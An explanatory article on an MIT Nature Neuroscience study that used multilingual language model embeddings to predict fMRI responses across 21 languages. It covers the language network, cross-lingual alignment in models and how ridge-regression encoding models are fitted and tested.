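# The MIT study of brain responses to 21 languages and the evidence for a shared representation of meaning

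## What did the MIT study find, and what background does it need?

On 23 November 2026 the journal *Nature Neuroscience* published "A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain", a study by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Saima Malik-Moraleda, Greta Tuckute and Evelina Fedorenko of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers scanned the brains of people listening to their native languages, 21 in all. They then used the output of multilingual language models, AI systems trained on text in many languages, to build a statistical predictor of brain activity. A predictor fitted on some of the languages also worked, without refitting, for speakers of a language left out of the fitting. The researchers conclude that part of the brain's response to language follows meaning and is similar across languages.

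The predictions are well above chance but far from perfect. For a left-out language, predicted and measured activity correlate at about 0.22 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. This figure comes from the preprint, as reported in Frontier's *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (2026), an entry in an online index of new research.

### Why the question was open

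Neuroscientists already knew that every language engages the same parts of the brain. De Varda and Fedorenko wanted to know whether the brain also processes every language in the same way, for instance whether a Korean speaker's brain works like that of a Hindi or Spanish speaker (Veerakone, 2026, *Many languages, one common neural code*, MIT's own release on the study).

These are separate questions because languages express the same content so differently. In Vietnamese, a tonal language, pitch distinguishes words, so the syllable *ma* can mean "ghost", "but" or "rice seedling" depending on its tone. English relies on word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" describe different events with the same words. Russian conveys much of that information through word endings. *Sobaka ukusila cheloveka* and *cheloveka ukusila sobaka* both mean "the dog bit the man", with different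 emphasis, because the final *-a* of *cheloveka* marks the man as the one bitten. Linguists call meaningful parts of words, such as this ending, morphemes.

A map of active brain areas can show that matching patches of tissue become active when an English speaker and a Russian speaker hear a story, but it can't show whether the two patches respond to the same thing. The English speaker's patch might respond to word positions and the Russian speaker's to word endings. Or both might respond to what the story is about, so that their activity rises and falls at the same points in the plot.

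Theory did not settle the matter either. A reviewer of the first preprint, whose comments appear in *Open reviews* (2025), pointed to Fedorenko's earlier work, which places the brain's language areas between the systems for perception and movement and those for general knowledge. The reviewer expected the perceptual and motor systems to differ a good deal between languages and the knowledge systems to be largely common to them. It is unclear what to expect from the language areas in between, because some of the rules for combining words are probably common to all languages and many are not.

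Comparisons between languages also have to account for language families, which are groups of languages descended from a common ancestor. English, Russian, Spanish and Hindi all belong to the Indo-European family, while Vietnamese and Korean do not. Related languages inherit vocabulary and grammar, so a similarity between the brains of English and Spanish speakers could come from that inheritance without reflecting anything about language in general. Past research did little to rule this out because, although humans use more than 7,000 languages, researchers have concentrated on Indo-European ones and above all on English, according to The Scientist's *Same Parts of the Brain Control Processing of Dozens of Languages*. The new study's 21 languages come from seven families, according to *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda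 and colleagues, 2025), which was presented at a conference the year before the new study.

### What the scanner measures

The brain data come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen rather than the electrical signals of nerve cells. These changes occur because active tissue draws in more oxygen-rich blood. The scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels and records one value per voxel in each image. In the main scanning protocol of *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* (Tuckute, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which comes from the same MIT laboratory, a voxel is about 2 millimetres on each side and a new image arrives every 2 seconds. A voxel that size holds hundreds of thousands of neurons, so each value reflects their combined activity.

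The change in blood oxygen peaks several seconds after the neural activity that caused it, so researchers have to realign a scan with the story before relating the two. In the first preprint, the MIT team shifted the recordings by 6 seconds, which the reviewer in *Open reviews* took to be a correction for this lag. The signal also blends the effects of neighboring words. In a standard reading task in Fedorenko's laboratory, words appear every 450 milliseconds, so a single image spans four or five of them, and the slow blood response blurs their effects further. fMRI can follow how a passage changes from one phrase to the next, but not the processing of a single syllable.

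The measurements also contain noise, because heads move, the scanner's baseline drifts, and attention wanders. Tuckute and colleagues included head movement, slow drift and outlier images in their statistical model to separate their effects from the response to language, but some noise always remains. The data behind the 21-language study are noisy too. When the team compared people who had listened to the same passage in the same language, roughly a third of the correlations between their responses were below zero, which surprised the reviewer in *Open reviews*. Noise can't be predicted, so a correlation of 0.22 is stronger than it looks on a scale that runs to 1.

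### The language network and the localizer

De Varda and colleagues tried to predict activity only in the language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond to language in any form but respond little to other tasks. Its best-known part, Broca's area in the left frontal lobe, was identified in the 1800s. Trafton (2026) reports in *The brain's language network is more extensive than previously thought* that the matching areas on the right side also contribute, especially to the social and emotional side of language.

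Scientists can draw boundaries in the brain in many ways, and Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) argue in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* that the one around the language network is real. By "natural kind" they mean a grouping based on how the areas respond and how closely they work together. Their evidence comes from brain imaging, electrodes inside the skull, and patients with speech, language and cognitive disorders.

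*The Extended Language Network* (Wolna, Wright and colleagues, 2026) has since identified 17 more areas that respond to both written and spoken language, including parts of the hippocampus and the cerebellum, using scans of 772 people. Most of these areas responded more to language than to a demanding nonverbal memory task. Even the extended network takes up less than 5 percent of the brain's grey matter. Researchers don't yet know what the additional areas contribute. The main analysis in the 2025 conference paper covers only the left-hemisphere core, so the finding about shared responses applies to that core.

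Locating the language network in a given person takes some work because its exact position varies between brains. Older studies aligned everyone's scans to a template and averaged them. If one person's language area sits slightly further forward than another's, the average mixes language tissue with neighbouring tissue. In the frontal lobe, some of that neighbouring tissue belongs to a different system, the multiple demand network, which becomes active during many kinds of effortful thinking.

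A localizer is a short scan that avoids this by comparing language with a control condition in each person separately. In the version that Tuckute and colleagues describe, participants read 12-word sentences one word at a time, such as "The speech that the politician prepared was too long for the meeting", and strings of pronounceable nonwords, such as "las tuping cusarists fick prell pront". Both conditions involve looking at letters and sounding them out, but only the sentences have words to recognise, grammar to work out and a meaning to assemble. Subtracting the response to nonwords from the response to sentences removes most of the activity that comes from seeing and sounding out letters.

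The researchers then search within five broad zones, three in the left frontal lobe and two in the left temporal lobe, which they derived from the scans of 220 other people. Within each zone, they keep the 10 percent of voxels with the strongest preference for sentences and use them as that person's language areas in every later analysis. Two runs of the standard task take about 12 minutes. The faster version, which shows each word for 200 milliseconds, needs only one run of three and a half minutes.

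The localizer gives stable results. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* reports that the sentence–nonword contrast picked out much the same areas in a given person across six versions of the task. A listening version finds nearly the same core areas as the reading version. It compares clips from *Alice in Wonderland* with copies that researchers have filtered and mixed with noise, which makes the words unintelligible but largely preserves the melody of the speech. *The cerebellum specializes for language* reports that the contrast also holds up in diverse languages. The MIT team relied on this when it used an English localizer for the first set of languages in its study, whose participants spoke English fluently.

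Sentences differ from nonwords in vocabulary, grammar and meaning, so a localizer that compares them finds tissue that responds to some mixture of the three. It cannot separate their effects, which is an important limitation for the claim about meaning.

### Forty-five languages in the same place

The study that established the common location appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in July 2022. Saima Malik-Moraleda and Dima Ayyash were its lead authors, and Fedorenko was its senior author. They scanned speakers of 45 languages from 12 families, two people per language, according to MIT News' *Whether speaking Turkish or Norwegian, the brain's language network looks the same*. A native speaker of each language recorded 24 short passages and three long ones from *Alice in Wonderland*, one of the most widely translated works of fiction. The participants also listened to nonsensical passages and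 did several other tasks that should not activate the language network, such as remembering locations in space.

The network appeared in roughly the same regions in speakers of all the languages. Scimex's *From Arabic to Ukrainian* reports that activity was generally stronger on the left side than on the right. The areas were also selective, since they did not respond during the spatial memory task. Activity in the frontal and temporal language areas rose and fell together, as it does in English speakers. Perhaps the most telling result is that speakers of different languages varied from one another no more than native English speakers vary among themselves.

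Scanning two people per language was a sensible use of scanner time, since the claim was about what 45 languages have in common and every language added a fresh test of it. The design is much weaker at detecting differences between languages. If the network of Turkish speakers sat slightly further back than that of Norwegian speakers, two brains from each group would not show it. The participants were probably not representative of the world's speakers either. Wolna and colleagues, who reused part of these data, describe their 66 native speakers of languages other than English as all proficient in English. People who know no English might conceivably have different brain responses, though nothing in the results gives any sign of that.

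Fedorenko told MIT News that the study extended "some findings from English to a broad range of languages", and the findings were unsurprising, according to the release. She also suggested that languages that rely on morphemes could place different demands on the language network than languages that rely on word order, and that speakers of tonal languages could have stronger links between the network and the auditory areas that register pitch.

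The 2022 measurements could not show what the network represents. They measured only how strongly an area responds to Alice compared with nonsense, how much more the left side responds than the right, and how closely the activity of two areas rises and falls together. If an area responds twice as strongly to intact speech as to noise in both Tamil and Finnish, it could be using the same internal code for both languages or two unrelated codes. To tell which, a researcher has to follow the response moment by moment and find which properties of the passage raise or lower it. This requires a way of describing the passages that works equally well for both languages. The laboratory already had the recordings in 2022, and twelve of the languages in the new study come from that collection. Multilingual language models provided the common description.

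### How the claim grew firmer

The study went through several public versions, and its wording changed between them. *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages*, the first preprint, appeared in February 2025. It used existing scans of 24 people for 12 languages and new scans of 27 people for nine more. In the abstract, the researchers inferred that the brain handles different languages partly in the same way, and they called this common part "plausibly related to a shared meaning space".

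In August 2025, de Varda and colleagues presented a short paper under the same title at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, with the same hedge in the abstract. In the discussion, they already made a stronger claim, writing that shared responses "are primarily driven by linguistic meaning". Their reasons were that word length and word frequency could not account for the transfer, and that they had found no evidence that similarity in grammar or sound explained it.

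A revised preprint had a new title, *Multilingual Computational Models Capture a Shared Meaning Component in Brain Responses across 21 Languages*, which moved "meaning" from the last line of the abstract into the title. The abstract was still hedged, and now described the shared component as one that "appears to be related to a shared meaning space". The journal title, "A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain", omits both the computational models and the hedge. According to Frontier, the published abstract also states the claim about meaning directly.

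"Plausibly" marks a guess that fits the data, "appears" marks a reading that some evidence favours, and the final title presents the claim as settled. In every version, the central result is that a predictor fitted on some languages works on others, which shows that something carries over between them. Concluding that this something is meaning requires a further argument, largely by ruling out alternatives, and the firmer title is justified only as far as the control analyses have done so. The change is not in itself a sign of overreach, because authors often strengthen their claims during peer review after adding analyses that reviewers asked for.

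Press coverage made stronger claims than the paper. The headline of MIT's release refers to "one common neural code", although Veerakone writes underneath that the brain "may represent meaning in much the same way". Gubailovsky's article (Губайловский, 2026) in the Russian magazine TechInsider has a headline that translates as "The brain encodes meaning identically, whatever language we speak". The data do not support "identically", because a predictor can carry over from Korean to Spanish at a correlation of 0.22 even when much of what the two brains do with a sentence differs.

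## How can one language model represent many languages in the same way?

A multilingual language model turns text in any of its languages into lists of numbers called embeddings. In Veerakone's release, Fedorenko says, "Those numbers show how the model represents that bit of language". The numbers can describe Korean and Spanish in the same way only if a Korean sentence and its Spanish translation get similar numbers. In many models this happens to a large extent, even though nothing in the training requires it.

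### From text to embeddings

A model first splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A multilingual model uses one list for all its languages. Common words usually have their own token, while rare words break into several pieces. The model then looks up a starting embedding for each token. At this point *bank* has the same numbers in a sentence about a river as in one about a loan, and the numbers for *dog* need not resemble those for the Spanish *perro*.

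The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens, and a small network transforms the result. After a few layers, the numbers for *bank* also reflect nearby words such as *river*. Embeddings that depend on the surrounding text are called contextualized.

Every layer produces a new list of numbers for each word, so a word has one embedding per layer. The early multilingual model mBERT, which Basirat (2025) examined along with other models in *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, has 12 layers, each with 768 numbers per token. To get a single embedding for a sentence, researchers have to pick a layer and a way to summarize the tokens, such as averaging their embeddings or using only the last one.

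### Masked, causal and encoder–decoder models

De Varda and colleagues took embeddings from 20 models with eight architectures. The models are of three kinds, which differ in their training task and in how much of the text can affect each embedding.

A masked model learns by predicting hidden tokens from the words on both sides. In "The dog ___ the man because he stepped on its tail", the end of the sentence helps the model predict the missing verb. mBERT and the later XLM-R work this way. A causal model, such as BLOOM or the models behind today's chatbots, predicts the next token from only the earlier ones. An encoder–decoder model, a design that suits translation, has two stacks of layers. The first processes the whole input, using the context on both sides of each word, and the second uses the first stack's output to write a text one token at a time.

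The difference matters for brain research because people in a scanner hear a story in order. A causal model's embedding of a word depends only on that word and the words before it, while a masked model's can also contain information from later in the sentence, which the listener has not heard yet. Causal models also gave the MIT team its best predictions within a language.

### Why translations end up close together

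Much multilingual training uses ordinary text in many languages, without marking which sentences are translations of each other. The model processes all the languages with the same parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. To predict how a report about an earthquake continues, it needs much the same information in Spanish as in Chinese, for instance that buildings collapse and aftershocks follow. The model has a limited number of parameters for dozens of languages, and storing that information once, with some extra parameters for each language's words, uses fewer of them than storing it separately for each language.

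Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, looked for shared representations in BLOOM, whose developers released copies from different stages of training. They chose 200 word senses, such as "earthquake" and "joy", and gathered sentences that did and did not contain each one. For each language, they then scored the model's neurons (units in its network, not brain cells) on how well their activity distinguished the two sets of sentences. Early in training, the best neurons for a concept differed considerably between languages. By the end, about a sixth of the top 500 were the same in any two languages, far more than the under 1 percent expected by chance, though most still differed. The non-English sentences were machine translations, which may make the languages look more alike than natural text would.

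The researchers also used these neurons to control what the model wrote. They identified the "earthquake" neurons using Spanish text, set them to their typical values for that concept, and let the model write without a prompt. A copy of the model from step 10,000 of training wrote about earthquakes in Spanish. A copy from step 400,000 also wrote about earthquakes, but mostly in English, so by then the neurons encoded the topic but not the language.

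Another possible cause is that languages share pieces of words, such as those in names and loanwords, which could help the model align them. Riemenschneider and Frank found that languages with the same script tended to align. But Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu also aligned closely, though each has its own script. These four belong to one family, so similar grammar may have helped.

Limited room can't be the whole explanation either. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) found that models that share no parameters, each trained on a single language, also arrive at similar arrangements of meaning, especially in the middle layers. Presumably this is because people who speak different languages write about much the same world. But separate models use different coordinates, so one model's embeddings have to be rotated to line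 up with the other's. Joint training gives the languages common coordinates, so a predictor fitted on embeddings from one language can use embeddings from another without this step.

Developers can also train for alignment directly, either by including translated sentence pairs in the training text or by adding a penalty that grows as the middle-layer embeddings of a translated pair move apart. *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) describes both methods in its review of earlier work, and warns that stronger alignment can make a model lose information specific to a language or culture. For example, a model that gave the Spanish *tú* and *usted* exactly the same embedding as the English *you* would lose the difference between informal and formal address. The MIT study included models with and without such explicit training.

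### Measuring how close translations are

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats two embeddings as arrows and compares their directions:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and ‖a‖ is the length of arrow a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions.

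Suppose a toy model uses only two numbers per sentence. It gives "The dog is asleep" the embedding (5, 1), "The cat is asleep" (4, 3) and "Prices rose in March" (1, 5). The Spanish translations get (5, 3), (3, 4) and (0, 4). For the two cat sentences, a · b is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24 and both arrows have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The same calculation for every pair gives this table:

| | El perro duerme (dog) | El gato duerme (cat) | Los precios subieron en marzo (prices) |
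|---|---|---|---|
| The dog is asleep | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| The cat is asleep | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Prices rose in March | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The true translations, on the diagonal, have an average cosine similarity of 0.96. The other pairs average 0.69, and "Prices rose in March" scores 0.90 with a sentence about a cat. A high cosine is informative only when compared with the scores of unrelated sentences in the same model, so careful studies subtract that baseline.

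A second measure avoids the problem by using ranks. For each English sentence, sort the Spanish ones by cosine and note the position r of the true translation. The mean reciprocal rank over N sentences is

MRR = (1/N) × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N)

The translations of the dog and price sentences rank first. The cat sentence's translation ranks second, behind the Spanish dog sentence, so the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1)/3, or about 0.83. A perfect score is 1. The score also depends on the number of candidates, since random ordering gives 0.61 on average with three candidates and less than 0.01 with a thousand.

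The first preprint of the MIT study used cosine similarity and reciprocal rank, but the reviewer in *Open reviews* found the description hard to follow. The quoted passage refers to averages over "all word pairs across languages", while the conference paper refers to sentences that translate each other. These tests are different because a model can match *dog* with *perro* and still confuse "the dog bit the man" with "the man bit the dog".

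### Where in the model languages meet

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, compared how four language models represent 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. Two of the models were trained mostly on English, one mostly on Chinese, and one, BLOOM, on a more balanced mix. At each layer, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the representations of each sentence and its translation, then subtracted the similarity for mismatched pairs. The difference was generally largest in the middle layers.

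They also checked whether this similarity reflects more than shared words. They compared English sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a logical notation that shows who sold what to whom, and with a copy of the notation in which the two names were swapped. In most of the models, the sentence's embedding was closer to that of the correct version, so the embeddings encode who did what as well as which words occur. BLOOM did little better than chance on this test.

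Wu and colleagues tested whether Llama-3 actually uses the common space by changing its embeddings as it wrote. They subtracted the embedding of "Bad" from that of "Good" and added the difference at a middle layer while the model continued a Spanish or Chinese text. The English words shifted the sentiment of the continuation about as well as Spanish or Chinese words did.

In the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an online publication of the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied individual features of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that responds to something recognisable, such as the idea of smallness or the presence of French text. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The parts of the computation that they labelled multilingual contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active in all three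 languages, but only 10 mattered enough to the answer to appear in the researchers' simplified diagrams for all three.

They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" that they had found using an English prompt. The model now gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. Replacing the features that track the language changed only the language of the answer. So the task and the language can be changed separately, at least for this simple question, although the researchers had to turn the new features up to six times their normal strength.

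Lindsey and colleagues also tested ordinary text, using paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. For each pair of translations, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either, and compared the result with that for unrelated paragraphs. The first and last layers were highly specific to each language, while the middle layers overlapped much more. This makes sense, since the first layers process the spelling of the input and the last ones produce words in a particular language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different alphabets. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) instead proposes that large models rely less on the common space because they have room for more language-specific neurons. The Anthropic comparison suggests that sharing increases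 with size, but it involves only two models.

Not every study finds a common space. Basirat trained small classifiers to identify the language of a word from its embedding, using aligned sentences in 21 languages. In the masked models, information about the language decreased in the middle layers and increased again near the end. In the causal models BLOOM and mGPT, it increased steadily from layer to layer, and Basirat concludes that these models mostly build a separate space for each language. Riemenschneider and Frank used a smaller version of BLOOM and a different classifier, and found that the information decreased in the middle layers, so the two results conflict.

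Even if Basirat is right about BLOOM, the model could still arrange sentences in the same way in each language. If every Korean sentence were the same distance and direction from its Spanish translation, and the two sets of points did not overlap, a classifier could always identify the language even though the sentences within each set had the same arrangement. Basirat's tests of sharing also looked at word classes, such as noun and verb, rather than meaning. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) disables either the shared or the language-specific parameters and measures how this affects the model's predictions of brain responses.

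### Do the models work in English?

The common space may favor English. Most training data are in English, and some researchers think models in effect translate other languages into English, process them, and translate back. If so, the embeddings of a Tamil story would represent its English translation better than the Tamil, and the MIT team's common description of 21 languages would be skewed toward English.

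Much of the evidence comes from a method called the logit lens. In its last step, a model multiplies the final embedding by a matrix W that gives every token in its list a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this last step early, to the embedding h from a middle layer:

p = softmax(W h)

The lens shows which token a model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. Wu and colleagues applied it to Llama-3 on 1,000 passages of Chinese. From layer 17 to layer 31, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word. In the model trained mostly on Chinese, English text instead passed through a stage that leaned toward Chinese. BLOOM had no clear intermediate language, and the lens mostly produced meaningless symbols, although BLOOM still represented translations similarly. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In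 English?* (2025), by Schut and colleagues, also uses the lens, and Lindsey and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that models privilege English.

The lens applies a step meant for the last layer, so it assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) points out that they often don't. A variant called the tuned lens first learns a correction for each layer. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared the two lenses on up to 12 models and 27 languages, along with a third method that identifies which language's typical embeddings a given embedding most resembles. On the same embeddings, the plain lens found substantially more English than the other two methods. Its English readings also tended to be weaker in more multilingual models.

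The tuned lens has its own bias, because its correction is fitted to the final layer and may shift every reading towards the output language. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different things and that none directly reveals an internal language. Basirat, who measured distances between languages instead of decoding words, found little evidence that models process other languages through English.

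An experiment that changes the model's behaviour gets around some of these problems. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took sentences that a model translated well in one language direction and badly in another. They copied the embedding of the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one. In Gemma 3, which has 34 layers, copying it at around layer 16 switched the output to English when the good run was translating into English. An embedding from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, as did an average over many sentences, so the copied embedding carried a bias towards English but no information about the content.

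Content came one layer later. From layer 17, an embedding from the same sentence improved the translation and one from a different sentence made it worse. In a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy was 22 percent when the matching embedding was copied at layer 16 and 71 percent when it was copied at layer 17. Which language other than English the model would use was settled only around layer 24. Two other models showed the same order.

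These results fit what Lindsey and colleagues describe in Claude, where the middle-layer features are multilingual but connect more strongly to English words, which makes English the default output. Because of that default, a logit lens would show English words even if the content itself were in no particular language. This account is probably the best reading of the evidence so far. It is less of a problem for the brain study than full translation into English would be, because an English preference that is the same for every sentence cannot explain how brain activity changes from one sentence to the next.

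### Languages with little training data

Alignment is probably weaker for languages with little text online, but *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found it between English and four such languages: Tagalog, Swahili, Northern Uzbek and Amharic. The study compared separate models, each trained on one language, using CKA, a measure that is high when the same sentences resemble each other in both models. CKA was 0.39 to 0.58 higher for correctly matched translations than for shuffled ones, about the same gap as for languages with plentiful data. Alignment increased as the researchers raised the amount of training text from 5 to 1,000 megabytes per language.

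Those models did not have to divide their parameters among languages, but small languages can fare worse inside a multilingual model. When Riemenschneider and Frank activated concept neurons they had found using Swahili text, BLOOM never produced Swahili text, and it tended to express concepts in English or Chinese whatever the source language. Basirat found that embeddings carried less information about their source language when that language was missing from the training data. A model can therefore place a Swahili sentence near its English translation and still miss much of what is particular to Swahili. In a brain study, that would make the shared part of the response easier to detect than the part that differs between languages.

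## How does an encoding model predict brain activity from text?

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from a language model's embeddings. It multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight and adds up the results, and the total is its prediction for that moment of the recording. Researchers fit the weights on one part of the brain data and test them on another, without changing the language model.

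A weighted sum can predict well only if the embeddings already contain information that is also in the brain's response. *Overview of the Voxelwise Encoding Model (VEM) framework*, a guide from Gallant Lab, a neuroscience laboratory in Berkeley, California, concludes from a successful prediction only that some of the information in the features is also represented in the brain activity. The brain could still arrive at that information in a completely different way from the model.

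### Matching words to scans

Researchers start with a transcript that lists when each word began. They run the text through the language model and save the embeddings from one layer. They also choose how much earlier text the model receives with each word. In *Alice in Wonderland*, "she" could be Alice or the Queen, and the last few words may not be enough to determine which.

Most teams try several layers, and the middle ones tend to predict best. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, found this pattern in all 36 model designs they compared. In the MIT study, intermediate-to-deep layers did best. Reporting only the highest-scoring layer slightly overstates a model's accuracy, because one layer out of a dozen may score highest by chance. Tang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Brain encoding models based on multimodal transformers*,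 avoided this by choosing the layer for each test recording based on results from the other recordings.

Each scan spans several words, so their embeddings have to be combined, usually by averaging. Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) compared the options on three collections of story recordings using *LITcoder*, a software library for building encoding models. Averaging the embeddings worked about as well as adding them up. Keeping only the embedding of the last token in each scan's text did worse, even though that embedding already reflects the words before it.

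The blood response also lags behind the words. According to training slides for AFNI, a program for analysing fMRI data, the signal starts to change 1 to 2 seconds after a brief burst of activity and takes another 4 to 5 seconds to rise, so it peaks 5 to 7 seconds after the activity. The MIT team's first preprint uses a 6-second shift, in the middle of that range, which pairs a scan at 20 seconds with the words at 14 seconds.

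Many other teams let the regression estimate the delay. Zada and colleagues gave it four copies of each embedding, delayed by 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, each with its own weights. This lets the timing differ from voxel to voxel, as it does in the brain. Gallant Lab's *Visualize the hemodynamic response* reports that a model with no delays performs far worse. When Binhuraib and colleagues added more and more delays, the benefit levelled off at around 9 to 12 seconds in two of their three collections.

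An embedding of 768 numbers needs 768 weights with a fixed shift but 3,072 with four delayed copies. A fixed shift is a reasonable compromise for a short recording.

### Fitting the weights

The embeddings now form a table X, with one row per scan and one column per feature. The measured brain response is a list y, with one value per scan. The encoding model's predictions are Xw, where w is the list of weights. Ridge regression, the usual method, chooses the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

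‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term adds up the squared prediction errors. The second adds up the squared weights and multiplies them by λ, a number that sets how heavily large weights count against a solution. The best weights are

w = (X′X + λI)⁻¹ X′y

X′ is the table X with its rows and columns swapped. X′X measures how strongly the features vary and how much they vary together, and X′y measures how closely each feature follows the brain response. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so adding λI to X′X increases each diagonal entry by λ. The exponent −1 means the matrix inverse, and multiplying by it is the matrix equivalent of division.

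With a single feature, the formula reduces to ordinary arithmetic. Suppose the feature is x = (−1, 0, 1) over three scans and the brain response is y = (−2, 0, 2). Then X′X is (−1)² + 0² + 1² = 2, and X′y is (−1)(−2) + 0 + (1)(2) = 4. With λ = 2, the weight is 4/(2 + 2) = 1. Without the penalty, it would be 4/2 = 2, which fits the three scans perfectly.

The penalty makes the fit worse here, but it is necessary when there are more features than scans. A five-minute recording with one scan every 2 seconds has 150 scans. With 768 features, infinitely many sets of weights can reproduce all 150 values exactly, including the noise. Gallant Lab's *Understand ridge regression and hyperparameter selection* notes that most of them predict new data poorly.

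An example with two features shows why. Suppose both equal (−1, 0, 1) in the example above. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly, so 1 and 1 fit as well as 100 and −98. If the features have values of 1 and 0.9 in a new scan, the weights 1 and 1 predict 1.9, while 100 and −98 predict 11.8. Ridge regression rules out the second pair because its squared weights are very large. With λ = 2, it gives each feature a weight of 2/3 and predicts about 1.27.

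No formula gives the right λ in advance, as *Fractional ridge regression* (2020) explains, so researchers try a range of values and keep the one that best predicts data not used to set the weights. They need separate data because λ = 0 would always give the best predictions on the data that set the weights. If the features contain no useful information about the brain response, the best choice is a λ so large that all the weights are close to zero.

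### Testing on held-back data

Cross-validation lets researchers use every part of the recording as test data without testing any weights on the data used to fit them. They divide the data into, say, five parts, fit the weights on four and test them on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been the test part once, then average the five scores.

Zada and colleagues had nine recording runs per person, so they fitted the model on eight and tested it on the ninth. To choose the penalty λ, they divided the training runs again and compared 20 values from 10 to 10¹⁹. The test run therefore affected neither the weights nor the penalty. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) also fits on eight runs and tests on a complete ninth.

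The score is usually Pearson's correlation between the predictions p and the measurements y:

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here p̄ and ȳ are the averages over all scans. The correlation is high when the two curves rise and fall together, even if one rises much further than the other. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter score, R², which also penalizes predictions of the wrong size. It compares the model's squared errors with those of a baseline that always predicts the average of the training data.

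### Carrying the weights to a second language

To test cross-language transfer, researchers apply the weights from one language to embeddings of a passage in another. In the example, the weight from the first language is 1. Suppose that in the second language the feature is (1, −1, 0) and the measured response is (0.5, −1.5, 1). The predictions are 1 × (1, −1, 0) = (1, −1, 0).

Both lists average zero, so the top of the formula is (1)(0.5) + (−1)(−1.5) + (0)(1) = 2. The bottom is √(2 × 3.5), or about 2.65, so r is about 0.76. The prediction matches the rise in the first scan and the dip in the second but misses the rise in the third. Three scans are far too few for the correlation to be meaningful in practice, but the calculation is the same with hundreds.

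The unpenalized weight of 2 would give predictions of (2, −2, 0) and the same r, but R² would fall from 0.57 to 0 because the predictions would be too large. For comparisons between languages, r is probably the better choice, since signal strength varies between people for reasons unrelated to language.

Success on the second language depends on the language model as well as the brain. The model has to code the two languages alike, so that a given number means the same thing in both. The speakers' brains also have to respond alike to whatever that number describes. Changing either one in the example ruins the prediction, although the weight is still 1:

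| Second language | Feature | Measured response | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and brain both match the first language | (1, −1, 0) | (0.5, −1.5, 1) | 0.76 |
| Model codes the passage the other way round | (−1, 1, 0) | (0.5, −1.5, 1) | −0.76 |
| Brain responds differently | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 0.5, −1.5) | 0.19 |

A poor score is hard to interpret. If a predictor fitted on Spanish fails on Tamil, Tamil speakers' brains may respond differently, or the language model may represent Tamil badly. A good score is more informative, though it directly shows only that embeddings and brain responses are related in the same way in both languages. That could happen even if the model and the brain both treated Tamil differently from Spanish, but the differences would have to match exactly across hundreds of features, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

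Tang and colleagues ran a similar test with stories and films instead of two languages, and their results illustrate both requirements. Five people listened to about two hours of stories and watched two hours of film clips. The features came from BridgeTower, a model trained on pictures with captions. Weights fitted on the stories also predicted responses to the films, and in many regions outside the visual cortex they did nearly as well as weights fitted on the films. In the visual cortex, the predictions from the story weights correlated negatively with the actual responses to the films. The features were the same for every region, so the difference must lie in the brain, which seems to respond in opposite ways to seeing something and hearing about it.

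Tang and colleagues also replaced BridgeTower with separate language and vision models, whose embeddings they then aligned with a linear mapping. Transfer became weaker. The brain recordings were the same, so this time the difference came from the models.

In that study, the same five people heard the stories and watched the films. A test across languages usually has to use different people for each language, and the reviewer in *Open reviews* raised this as a concern about the MIT design. If a predictor does worse on a new language than on the one it was trained on, the cause may be the new people rather than the new language. To make the comparison fair, the reviewer suggested also testing within-language prediction on new people.

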